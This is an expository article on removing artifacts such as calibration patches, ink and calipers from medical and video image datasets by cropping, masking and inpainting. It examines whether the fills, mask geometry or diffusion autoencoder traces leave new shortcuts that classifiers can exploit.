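# Whether inpainting and other preprocessing can remove dataset artifacts without leaving new traces a model can exploit

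## Artifacts in image datasets and the methods for erasing them

A dataset artifact is a feature of a set of images that comes from how people made or collected them and is irrelevant to the task. It can be visible, like a ruler beside a mole, or hidden, like the noise pattern of one camera. An image classifier learns whatever pixel patterns correlate with the labels, and ordinary training does not favor the mole over the ruler. If rulers appear mostly beside cancers, a ruler predicts cancer in that dataset. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not where people will use the model. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* that a model that relies on a shortcut scores well at first, then gets worse once the cue is gone.

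The common remedy is to erase the artifact before training, often by inpainting, which replaces a chosen region of an image with plausible new pixels. This may not work, because the blank box or slightly wrong texture left behind could correlate with the label as closely as the artifact did, giving the model a new shortcut.

### Coloured patches and other artifacts

The best-studied case comes from dermatology. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a large public archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Many of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch, which is an elliptical colour calibration chart, near the edge of the frame. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) in its copy of the archive had a patch, while none of the 2,506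 malignant images did.

The counts differ slightly between copies of the dataset. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images, while *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports patches in 9,209 of 19,370 benign images, or 48%. Every copy has the same skew of patches toward benign images. In Nauta's copy, the rule "patch means benign" is never wrong, and it correctly classifies 41% of all the images without using any information about the lesion. The rule is useless in a clinic, where a doctor could photograph a melanoma next to a calibration chart.

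*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that the images with patches consistently show the lesion at a lower scale and may be easier to classify for that reason. If so, scale would be a co-occurring cue, meaning a feature outside the erased region that tends to appear with the artifact and remains after the artifact is erased.

Other fields have their own artifacts. Surgeons and dermatologists outline areas of interest on the skin in ink, which then appears in the photograph. Fetal ultrasound images contain text and calipers, the small crosses that a clinician places on the screen to measure a structure. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, observe that both the text and the arrangement of the calipers reveal which part of the fetus the image shows. In chest X-rays, the usual example is the drain,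 a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the drain is therefore identifying patients who have already been diagnosed.

The problem also arises outside medicine. In *DABACO*, Gómez-Cárdenes, Marichal-Hernández and Martín-Doñas (2026) built a video dataset for locating screens. They put square black-and-white codes in the corners of the displayed picture so that software could annotate the corners automatically. They then had to erase the codes, or a model would have learned to find the codes instead of the screens.

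### How masks are made

Most erasing methods need a mask, which marks the pixels to replace. The fill is the content that replaces them, and it may be a constant, noise, interpolated values or generated content. A trace is anything in the processed image that reveals that an artifact was there or that someone edited the image. A trace is usable if it also correlates with the label, because a model can then use it to predict the label. Even with a perfect fill, the position, size and shape of the edited region (the mask geometry) can carry information.

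A mask is a black-and-white image the same size as the photograph. Drawing masks by hand is the slowest way to make them. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, did this for ink and for vignetting (the dark corners or black circular border that a lens can leave) across the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC dataset. For ink, an annotator laid a black layer over the photograph, lowered its opacity, traced each mark in bright green and raised the opacity again. For vignetting, the annotator stretched a black circle on a white layer until it covered the clear part of the picture. Reviewers then audited the results. The team produced masks for 9,187 vignetted images and 621 images with ink. A segmentation network called ChimeraNet drafted the masks for hair and for another 3,445 images with ruler marks, and people corrected them where necessary.

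A few lines of code can select an artifact that has a distinctive colour. Mikolaj and colleagues selected every pixel within a yellow range of hue, saturation and brightness, because the text and calipers in their training images were always yellow. The patches in ISIC images are harder to isolate, because colour ranges wide enough to catch blue, red and green patches sometimes catch skin and moles as well. *Using Spatial Logic and Model Checking for Nevus Segmentation* (2020) therefore also requires the region to lie at the border of the image, cover no more than 40% of it and have a compact shape.

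To find patches in skin images, Rieger and colleagues ran SLIC, an algorithm that divides an image into small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, and kept the regions whose average colour differed substantially from what they call a typical Caucasian skin tone. This mostly works because a patch usually forms its own region, but the rule would presumably need retuning for an archive with darker skin.

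Automatic masks tend to miss the rim of the artifact. Nauta and colleagues reused Rieger's masks and found that some did not fully cover the patch. This is a problem for inpainting because it fills the hole using the surrounding pixels. If those include a thin line of leftover blue, the method may spread blue across the hole and recreate the patch.

The standard precaution is dilation, which grows the mask outward by a fixed margin. Nauta and colleagues used a 9×9-pixel ellipse, which adds about four pixels on each side. Mikolaj and colleagues used a 3×3 square, which also joins neighbouring letters into one region, and Gómez-Cárdenes and colleagues dilated by two pixels. However, a bigger mask destroys more of the genuine image.

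### Methods that throw pixels away

The crudest method is to discard every image that has the artifact. It alters no pixels and needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, not a mask. Classifiers can supply these labels. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) describes separate classifiers for seven kinds of artifact, fine-tuned on one annotated ISIC dataset and then run on a larger one. Rieger and colleagues discarded the images with patches and trained one of their comparison models on the rest.

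Excluding images with artifacts shrinks the dataset. Dropping the images with patches from Nauta's copy of the archive would remove 41% of it, all benign, and raise the malignant share of the rest from 11% to 20%. The loss could be far worse for ultrasound, because marked images make up a large part of what hospitals have stored. The unmarked images also tend to be of lower quality, since clinicians put measurement marks on the best frames.

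Cropping removes the margin of an image, including any artifacts and context in it. Applying the same crop to every image requires no mask and almost no computation. The method suits artifacts near the border. Mikolaj and colleagues used a similar method as a first step. They located the ultrasound probe's cone-shaped field of view, kept the largest connected region and blacked out everything around it, which removed most of the grey and blue text that the scanner prints in the corner.

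In object segmentation, the mask marks what to keep instead of what to remove. For skin images, a segmentation model outlines the lesion, and a constant colour replaces everything else, including rulers, patches and healthy skin. This requires an outline for every image, and usually a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. It cannot remove an artifact that lies on top of the object. Mikolaj and colleagues ruled it out because the calipers in their images lie on the anatomy that the classifier has to recognise.

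### Methods that fill the hole

The simplest fill is a constant. Mikolaj and colleagues compared six ways of removing text and calipers, starting with black boxes. They blacked out the bounding box of each connected piece of the mask. This method needs only a mask, but it overwrites good pixels inside the box and leaves the position and layout of the calipers visible.

A slightly subtler method replaces the text with noise. The same team drew a rectangle around each piece of text, widened it by five pixels in every direction, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the non-text pixels inside it. They then replaced only the text pixels with random values around that mean, using a tenth of the measured standard deviation as the spread. They also tried the full standard deviation and a hundredth of it, and chose among the three by accuracy on validation images.

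Interpolation replaces the same pixels with values computed from the known pixels around the hole, giving nearer pixels more weight. It needs very little computation and no training data. The filled region is smooth regardless of the surrounding texture.

A more careful relative of interpolation is the fast-marching method, which Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*, introduced and which many people still use because the free software library OpenCV includes it. The user supplies an image and a mask, and the algorithm replaces the pixels where the mask is not zero, as OpenCV's *Image Inpainting* explains. It starts at the edge of the hole and works inward, always taking next the pixel closest to the original edge. For a missing pixel p it looks at the known pixels q within a small radius and computes

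I(p) = Σ w(p,q) · [I(q) + ∇I(q)·(p − q)] / Σ w(p,q)

Here I is brightness and ∇I is its gradient, the direction and rate at which brightness changes. Extending each known neighbour's brightness along its gradient gives an estimate for p, and the method averages these estimates using the weight w. The weight is the product of three factors. The first is larger for neighbours that lie along the direction in which the fill is advancing, the second falls with the square of the distance from p, and the third is larger for neighbours at about the same depth from the edge of the hole as p. For a colour image, the algorithm does this separately for each channel.

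Telea's method changes only masked pixels and needs very little computation. Telea's program filled about 15% of an 800×600 image in under three seconds on an 800 MHz PC. The method blurs holes more than 10 to 15 pixels across, which hardly matters for a caliper cross but does for a calibration patch. Gómez-Cárdenes and colleagues used it on their corner codes with a radius of one pixel, while Telea usually uses three to ten. They acknowledge that the fill leaves artificial textures, and they released the original frames and the masks so that others can try a different fill.

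Trained networks learn how to fill holes from examples instead of following a hand-written averaging rule. Nauta and colleagues used the convolutional network from *Image Inpainting via Generative Multi-column Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2018), which builds up different components of the image in parallel columns. It learns by filling artificial holes in intact pictures and comparing the result with the original. Their copy had already been trained on celebrity faces with rectangular holes. They then trained it on ISIC images for 25 passes through the data, using random elliptical holes near the border to imitate the patches. They excluded every image with a real patch so that the network would learn to fill holes only with skin. They suspect that longer training would have improved the fills, but they lacked the computing power.

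Mikolaj and colleagues trained two networks of a different kind, which redraw the entire marked image, so any pixel may change, including those far from the text. The first was a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and expands it again with links between the two halves. It was trained to reproduce images already cleaned by interpolation, so at best it could learn to imitate interpolation. The second was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The team made the GAN's training set by pasting yellow markings at random places onto cleaned images. Once trained, both networks ran about twice as fast as the classical methods, though the classical methods ran only on an ordinary processor.

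Diffusion models are currently the favoured method for inpainting. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies that apply them to medical images, with artifact removal among the main uses. During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This takes many passes and a lot of computing, so latent diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. An encoder shrinks the image to a smaller array of numbers, the network denoises this array, and a decoder expands the result to full size. For inpainting, the known part of the image guides the denoising.

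This autoencoder round trip of compressing and decoding affects the whole image, so even pixels far outside the mask can change slightly unless a later step pastes the originals back. *Echo-DM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in ultrasound, where decoding can disturb the fine speckle of untouched tissue. The system needs no mask once trained, but its training used roughly 20,000 pairs of marked and clean images. Its last stage blends the original background back in but keeps a small amount of generated content even there.

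They also timed Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose latent-diffusion model, at about three seconds per image, while the main version of their own model took 1.2 seconds. Stable Diffusion came closer to the true tissue in the marked regions with exact masks than with masks predicted by another network, so errors in the mask carry over into the fill.

Some researchers now prompt a general image editor instead of using a special-purpose model. *MedQA-MM* (2026) instructs the editor to remove arrows and outlines inside a transparent mask, including "faint ghost strokes", and to leave everything outside the mask unchanged.

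### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Experiments on erasure repeatedly report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, here malignant lesions, that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the classifier labels a lesion malignant. Nauta and colleagues set theirs at 0.4, below the more usual 0.5, to catch more cancers.

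Suppose three malignant images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four benign ones score 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier flags two of the three malignant images (67% sensitivity) and clears three of the four benign ones (75% specificity).

AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive higher than a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The seven images make twelve malignant–benign pairs, and the malignant image has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

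A classifier can achieve a good AUC by relying on the wrong cue. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a classifier on 24,000 X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.85 when every collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, but 0.77 when none did.

A classifier could ignore the skin in ISIC images and give every image with a patch a low score and every other image the same high score. On Nauta's copy of the archive, it would catch every cancer and clear 46% of the benign lesions, with an AUC of about 0.73, counting ties as half. If erasing the patches left any trace that marked the same 8,973 images, a classifier could use that trace to get the same results.

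## What erasure must achieve to leave no usable trace

Erasing the coloured patches achieves little if a classifier can still tell which images had them. To state exactly when that happens, let Y be the label, benign or malignant, and let A be 1 if the photograph contains the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. Let S be the true content, which is everything about the scene except the artifact, such as the lesion, skin type, lighting and camera. S does not determine every pore or speck of sensor noise, so many slightly different photographs share the same S. The cleaning step T turns the photograph X into a cleaned image T(X).

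### The condition for perfect removal

Imagine many photographs with the same content, some with a patch and some without. After cleaning, nobody should be able to do better than guessing which ones had the patch. The fill doesn't have to recover the exact skin under the patch. It only has to be as varied as real skin, and varied in the same way. Formally, for every s,

P(T(X) | S = s, A = 1) = P(T(X) | S = s, A = 0)

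Most pipelines don't alter unmarked images, so the right-hand side is the distribution of untouched photographs. But the processed images don't have to look realistic to meet the condition. If every patch lies within 40 pixels of the border, cropping 40 pixels from each edge of every image meets it, because marked and unmarked images lose the same region.

Even perfect removal does not guarantee that a classifier will stop identifying the marked images. If the label affects the photograph only through S and A, the condition gives

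P(T(X) | A, Y) = Σ P(T(X) | S = s) · P(S = s | A, Y), summed over s

The first factor no longer depends on A, but the second still does, because it describes which scenes originally had the artifact. Suppose one clinic took all the photographs with patches, photographed only benign moles and used a camera with a slight blue cast. A perfect eraser would remove the patches but leave the blue cast, which a model could use to identify the same benign images.

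Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier on original images from the ISIC archive and tested it on benign ones. It correctly classified 78.8% of the images whose patches they had inpainted, but only 53.7% of the images that never had a patch. The classifier saw no inpainted images during training, so it could not have learned to associate inpainting with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may be more common beside lesions that are clearly benign. Leftover patch colour could also explain some of the gap.

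A classifier should use the visible features of a clearly benign mole, but a mole's small size in the image is a shortcut when it results from the photographer standing further back. The condition treats both as part of S, so someone still has to decide which parts of the scene a model may use.

### Which kind of independence to require

A stricter goal would be for the cleaned image to carry no information about A. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies this goal for representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. It defines perfect erasure as I(T(X); A) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

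The paper also proves that an eraser can keep at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. When the artifact's presence can be determined from the image, this limit is the original information minus the information in A. Patches appear in 41% of Nauta's images, so the unavoidable loss would be just under one bit per image.

In the ISIC archive, removing all information about A, whether an image had a patch, would also remove information about the diagnosis. If cleaned images carried no information about A, each would have a 41% chance of having had a patch. Every image with a patch is benign, so each cleaned image would have at least a 41% chance of being benign. Even an obviously cancerous lesion could not get a probability of malignancy above 59%.

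It makes more sense to require independence among images with the same label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show when this is the right test in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), where X(a) is what the input would have been with A set to a and everything else unchanged, so adding or removing a patch would never change the output.

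Ordinary data contain only one version of each photograph, so nobody can check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a testable consequence, which depends on the direction of causation between label and features. When the label causes the features, as a melanoma causes the skin's appearance, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of A within each label. When the features cause the label, as when readers judge a review helpful because of its text, the output may instead have to be independent of A overall.

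The choice between the two forms of independence affected the results of their text experiments. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" to create an artificial shortcut, then penalized models for violating one form or the other. Changing these alterations flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions with the correct penalty, compared with at least 2.8% with the wrong one. On real product reviews where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the irrelevant feature.

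Passing the test is still weak evidence. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of such independences limits how often the output would change if A changed. Suppose a classifier labels as malignant half the images with patches and half of those without. It might be ignoring the patches, or adding or removing a patch might flip every prediction, with the flips in each direction cancelling out. The ISIC data also contain no malignant images with patches to test.

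Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that A does not affect. If an eraser passes only the marked images through an autoencoder, every pixel might depend on A, and the only exactly invariant classifier would then give every image the same answer. A very small dependence may be harmless in practice, but the theorem covers only exact invariance.

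### What cleaning can and cannot add

A program that sees only the image cannot add information about the label. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(T(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

T(X) depends only on X and perhaps some random numbers, so anyone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from T(X). X and T(X) together therefore carry exactly as much information about Y as X alone. T(X) is part of that pair, so it cannot carry more information about Y than X does.

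An automatic pipeline therefore cannot create a shortcut unless the original images already contain information that predicts the label. If it selects patches by colour and fills them, the fills can predict the label only if the patches did, or if something else that triggered the colour rule did. For example, if the rule sometimes selected dark moles as well as patches, the fills would carry information about moles.

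However, the inequality assumes unlimited computing power, and processing may make the same information much easier for a real classifier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a language model until someone decrypts it. They define usable information as the improvement in prediction that a given family of models can get from an input, and they show that processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the inequality because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

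The same can happen with artifacts. Drawing a black box over a thin grey ruler mark at the edge of a photograph could strengthen the shortcut, because a small network might overlook the mark but would easily detect the box.

In an extreme case from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), one network looked at a whole handwritten digit and selected a single pixel to keep. A second network then identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. The two networks had trained together, and the first had learned to encode the digit in the pixel's position.

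The inequality no longer applies if the editor has information from outside the image. Suppose every photograph is pure noise, and an editor puts a black square on the left of the benign ones and on the right of the malignant ones. The edited images now reveal the label completely, even though the originals carried no information about it. Real cases would be less obvious. An annotator who knows the diagnosis might trace the ink marks around melanomas more carefully, or one team might clean the malignant images and another the benign ones.

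*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves two results about methods that hide parts of an input. If the true label guides the choice of what to hide, the remainder can predict the label better than the full input does. This cannot happen on average if the choice depends only on the input. In the paper's example, hiding "denies" in a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain" could raise a patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

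It is therefore safest if the people or software making the masks have no access to the labels. A mask-drawing network trained on labelled images also needs care, because it may have memorized the labels and could leak them when it processes the same images again.

### Detectable, usable and used

A trace is detectable if some classifier can separate cleaned images from untouched ones better than chance. A researcher can check this by training such a classifier.

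A detectable trace is usable only if it is still linked to the label among images with otherwise similar content. If half the benign images and half the malignant ones contain the same kind of fill in the same kinds of places, the fills may be obvious, but they don't help with diagnosis. Checking for this link requires the labels as well as the detector.

A particular model might ignore a usable trace because the lesion is easier to detect, or because training ended before it learned the trace. The direct way to check whether the model uses the trace is to add or remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

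Researchers sometimes try to answer the last question by looking for the information inside the model. They freeze a trained network, replace its final layer and train the new layer to predict the suspect feature. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a study of chest X-ray models that might be using a patient's race, argues that this is not enough.

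Being able to recover a feature from a network's internals doesn't show that the network uses it. One paper illustrates this with a toy task of classifying coloured shapes by colour. The network's internal features may contain both colour and shape, while its final layer gives no weight to shape. A new final layer trained on those features could then recover shape perfectly, although the original never used it. The paper compares this method to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. Failure to recover a feature would suggest that the model doesn't use it, but success wouldn't show that it does. Likewise, recovering the locations of filled regions from a network's features wouldn't show that the network relies on them.

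### Four routes by which information survives

Information about an artifact can survive through an incomplete mask, the signature of the fill, mask geometry or co-occurring cues.

An incomplete mask leaves part of the artifact in the image. The remains can be very faint, because software usually blends the edges of text and arrows into the background. *MedQA-MM* includes extra instructions for repeating an edit when the first attempt falls short. The editor must remove the blended edge pixels in one version, clean "the full stroke plus its soft edge halo" in another, and avoid adding new arrows, labels or highlights in a third, since these would be new artifacts.

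A fill's signature is whatever distinguishes the new pixels from real ones, such as a constant colour, missing grain or a texture typical of one generator. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that networks trained to recognize ordinary inpainting were over 95% accurate. One network's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when it was trained only on crops of the filled region, so much of the signature lay elsewhere in the image. A classifier can exploit a detectable signature only if the classes contain different numbers or kinds of fills.

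To work out how much mask geometry reveals, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the contribution of the mask M from that of the pixels:

I(T(X); Y) = I(T(X); Y | M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y | T(X))

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the cleaned pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the label information in the mask alone. The last is the label information the mask would still add once the cleaned image is known. If a constant fill makes the mask easy to recover, the last term is zero, and all the label information in the mask passes into the cleaned image. A fill that hides the mask makes the last term larger, which cancels some of the leak.

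Rong and colleagues measured the second term indirectly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their masks marked the pixels that mattered most to a trained classifier. A new network given only these black-and-white masks classified the images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Masks for stickers or rulers probably reveal much less, because nobody places them according to which pixels matter to a classifier.

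Researchers have tried to make the masks harder to recover by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with direct neighbours counting twice as much as diagonal ones, and adding a little noise. A small network that could spot constant fills almost perfectly made far more mistakes with these noisy averages.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied skull-stripping, a routine step in which software blacks out everything outside the brain. They used 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. The average AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.71 on whole-head scans and 0.82 after skull-stripping. When they also reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removed the grey tissue texture, the AUC was still between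 0.78 and 0.82.

The software made the masks from the scans alone, so by the data-processing inequality it could not have added information about the disease. It seems to have made the outline of the brain easier for a small network to use. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so part of the outline is a real sign of illness, and Tinauer and colleagues' term "shortcut" may be too strong. One black-and-white version without skull-stripping also reached 0.78, and results varied a lot between training runs.

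Co-occurring cues are the hardest to deal with because often nobody knows what they are. Data from several sources can help expose them, since a true sign of cancer should predict cancer in every clinic, while a camera's colour cast should not. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) states this idea mathematically, and one of its criteria requires the sources to differ enough that every possible spurious direction in the data shows up in some comparison between them. Data from ten clinics that all use calibration charts in the same way would not meet this criterion. Fewer sources can suffice if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

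### The ISIC patches as a worked example

In Nauta's copy of the archive, benign images outnumber all others 7.7 to 1. Patches appear in 46.5% of the benign images and in no others. Suppose an automatic eraser fills every patch and changes nothing else.

If a classifier recognizes every fill and never raises a false alarm, a fill means benign with certainty, just as a patch did.

Now suppose the fills are good, and the classifier notices only 60% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the images that have no fill. The chance of a flag on a benign image is

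0.465 × 0.60 + 0.535 × 0.05 = 0.306

The probability of a flag on a malignant image is the false-alarm rate, 0.05. A flag is therefore 0.306 / 0.05, or about 6.1, times as likely on a benign image as on a malignant one. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 7.7 × 6.1, or about 47 to 1, that a flagged image is benign. In the whole archive, the classifier would flag about 5,900 benign images and 125 malignant ones.

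The flag alone would give an AUC of about 0.63, against 0.73 for the original patches, but it could still do harm when combined with other evidence. Suppose a lesion has a 50% probability of being malignant based on its appearance. If the flag is independent of appearance within each class, it lowers that probability to 14%. This is below Nauta's 40% threshold, so the classifier would classify the lesion as benign.

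The ratio depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the classifier still detected 60% of fills but wrongly flagged only 1% of the other images, the ratio would be about 28. With 20% false alarms, it would fall to about 1.9. A fill that looks convincing to people can therefore leave a strong clue if the classifier almost never flags real skin.

If a classifier learns to recognize fills, Nauta and colleagues suggest adding random fills to the training images. If 46.5% of the malignant images, about 1,165 of them, get fills identical in kind and placement to those in the benign images, the chance of a flag becomes 30.6% in both classes, and the ratio is 1. The ratio stays at 1 however well the classifier recognizes fills.

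The balance depends on where the added fills go. Suppose 90% of the fills that replaced real patches lie near the border, but only 40% of the added fills do, and assume the classifier detects every fill. A fill near the border then appears in 41.8% of benign images and 18.6% of malignant ones, a ratio of 2.25, which raises the odds that an image is benign from 7.7 to about 17. A fill nearer the middle is six times as likely in a malignant image and lowers those odds to about 1.3. Copying the positions and shapes of the added fills from the real patches would bring both ratios back to 1.

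## Traces that inpainting leaves in the pixels

In the ISIC example, the harm depends on how often a classifier detects inpainted regions and how often it misclassifies real skin as inpainted. Both rates vary with the inpainting method, and the newest methods do not always leave the fewest traces.

### Stretched pixels and dark corners

When Gómez-Cárdenes and colleagues used Telea's method to erase the square codes from their video frames, they could see virtually no trace on smooth backgrounds. On moderately textured ones, the fill looked like a square divided into four triangles of stretched pixels that met at the centre. Where a code lay close to the screen's dark frame, the fill pulled dark pixels inward and left a dark diagonal cut across the corner.

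The triangles probably arise because the algorithm works inward from the edge, so the colours along each side of a square hole fill the region nearest that side, and the four regions meet along the diagonals. The team also used a radius of one pixel, so each new pixel depended only on its immediate neighbours, and a streak at the edge could extend to the middle. The dark cuts have the same cause as the blue smears around badly masked patches.

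These traces would be unusually useful to a model trained to find the corners of the screen. The centre of each code sat on a corner, so the fill marks the position the model has to predict. The team also used the labelled corner positions to place the masks. In 43% of the frames, those positions came from tracking the corners between frames, often because the software could not find the codes directly. In such a frame, the fill might show the corner more clearly than the blurred or hidden code did. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the labels guided the editing.

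Gómez-Cárdenes and colleagues warn that a large network might use the artificial textures as cues, but they did not test this. They evaluated a set of hand-written rules and an off-the-shelf network, which could not have learned the traces because neither was trained on the dataset. They also did not count how often each kind of trace occurred.

### Flaws that people see and miss

In *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured visible flaws on a larger scale. They asked five people with a background in photography or design to mark anything that looked wrong in 4,795 pictures, each with a hole filled by one of three neural networks. The labellers saw a box around the general area, but neither the original picture nor the outline of the hole. They found nothing to mark in 832 pictures, or 17%. On average, the marked flaws covered 30% of the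 hole.

The team then trained a network on these labels and used it to look for flaws in more fills by LaMa, one of the three inpainting networks. Larger holes had proportionally more flaws, and fills were worse in pictures of rooms and shops than in pictures of forests and beaches. Skin may be easier to fill because it has few straight lines to break, but the study used only pictures of scenes.

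The labels are also quite subjective, so whether a fill counts as "nearly perfect" depends partly on who is looking. When three other people re-marked 479 of the pictures, the area that they and the original team both marked was only 37% to 46% of the area that either marked.

Zhang and colleagues also report a failed experiment that is more relevant to dataset cleaning, in which they pretrained their network using the whole hole as a rough stand-in for the flaws. The network quickly learned fine-grained traces along the edge of the hole, which were useless for finding the flaws that people object to. They give no accuracy figure, but a classifier could learn the same traces if the holes correlated with the diagnosis.

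People are much worse than networks at spotting diffusion inpainting. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* describes a study in which 153 participants judged whether single images were real or edited. They labeled 64% of the inpainted images as edited, but also 28% of the real photographs. The two best detectors in the paper were about 97% accurate. Checking a cleaned dataset for leftover traces by eye is therefore a weak test.

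### Why latent diffusion changes the whole picture

The autoencoder round trip in latent diffusion weakens the finest detail across the whole picture, including in regions that nobody meant to edit.

The paper's explanation treats a photograph x as a scene plus random noise from the camera sensor. For every block of 8×8 pixels, which contains 192 numbers, the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores only four. That leaves almost no room for the random speckle of individual pixels. If the autoencoder learns by minimizing the squared difference between input and output, its best output is the average of all the photographs that would share the same code z. Averaging cancels any noise that the code does not record. The law of total variance expresses this as

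Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The left side is the variation in the original photographs. The first term on the right is the variation that the reconstruction keeps, and the second is what it loses. Suppose the pores in a patch of skin contribute a variance of 16 and the sensor noise contributes 9. If the code records the pores perfectly and the noise not at all, the variance falls from 25 to 16. The same split applies separately to coarse and fine detail, and the loss is greatest in the finest detail because most of it is noise.

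This derivation assumes that the code does not depend on the noise and that squared error dominates the training. Real autoencoders also train on losses that reward sharp-looking output, which could add grain that was not in the original, so measurements are also necessary. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image's reconstruction error correlated at 0.94 with the amount of fine detail in the original. The correlation was almost identical in two later models, SDXL and FLUX.1.

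*DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) found the same loss with different data. Three generators inpainted real photographs, and patches outside the mask were compared before and after. With all three, these supposedly untouched patches lost much of their fine detail, and their frequency profile moved toward that of generated images.

A network can learn this trace even though people can hardly see it. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) trained a detector only on real photographs and their autoencoder reconstructions, and the detector could still recognize images generated by latent-diffusion models. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method with several autoencoders. The reconstructions had the same visible content as the originals, but each autoencoder left its own features in them, and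 a detector trained on one autoencoder's reconstructions performed poorly on images from the others.

### Separating the fill from the background

An inpainted image differs from the original photograph both inside and outside the hole. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tested which difference detectors respond to, using 30,000 photographs, each with an inpainted version and a copy of that version with the original pixels restored everywhere outside the hole. All three versions used identical JPEG settings so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

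They then varied the fill and the background separately and tested the results with Corvi2023, a detector designed to recognize images from diffusion models. They also included images from RePaint, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder.

| Image | Generated fill | Background passed through autoencoder | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
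| Photograph passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted image with the real content put back in the hole | No | Yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainted image | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted image with the original background restored | Yes | No | 11% |
| RePaint image | Yes | No | 10% |

Corvi2023 flagged 91% of photographs that had gone through the autoencoder without being edited. For inpainted images, replacing the generated content with real content lowered the rate by one percentage point, while restoring the background lowered it by 78. Three other detectors flagged between 61% and 94% of the unedited photographs, so the effect varies in size but is not limited to Corvi2023.

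A linear classifier separated inpainted images from real ones with an AUC of 0.941 using only the background's power spectrum, which measures how much variation the background contains at each scale from coarse to fine. The AUC was 0.612 with colour alone and 0.658 with texture measurements. Restoring the original background made the two backgrounds identical, so the AUC was then exactly 0.500.

The autoencoder caused nearly all of the shift in the background's spectrum. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any diffusion reproduced 97.3% of it.

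Suppose someone cleaned the ISIC archive by running only the images with coloured patches through Stable Diffusion. Every processed image would be benign, and each would carry the trace throughout, including in the lesion. A classifier could then recognise benign images without finding the filled region, even if the fill were flawless or the image were cropped tightly around the lesion.

Ordinary image processing doesn't reliably remove the trace either. The detector Corvi2023 was 94% accurate at telling inpainted images from real ones, and still 77% accurate after heavy blurring and 80% after JPEG compression at quality 80. The size of the effect on skin photographs is unknown, since the benchmark contains faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes. It may differ from the benchmark results, because the shift in the spectrum varied with the type of scene and was about twice as large for rooms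 as for streets.

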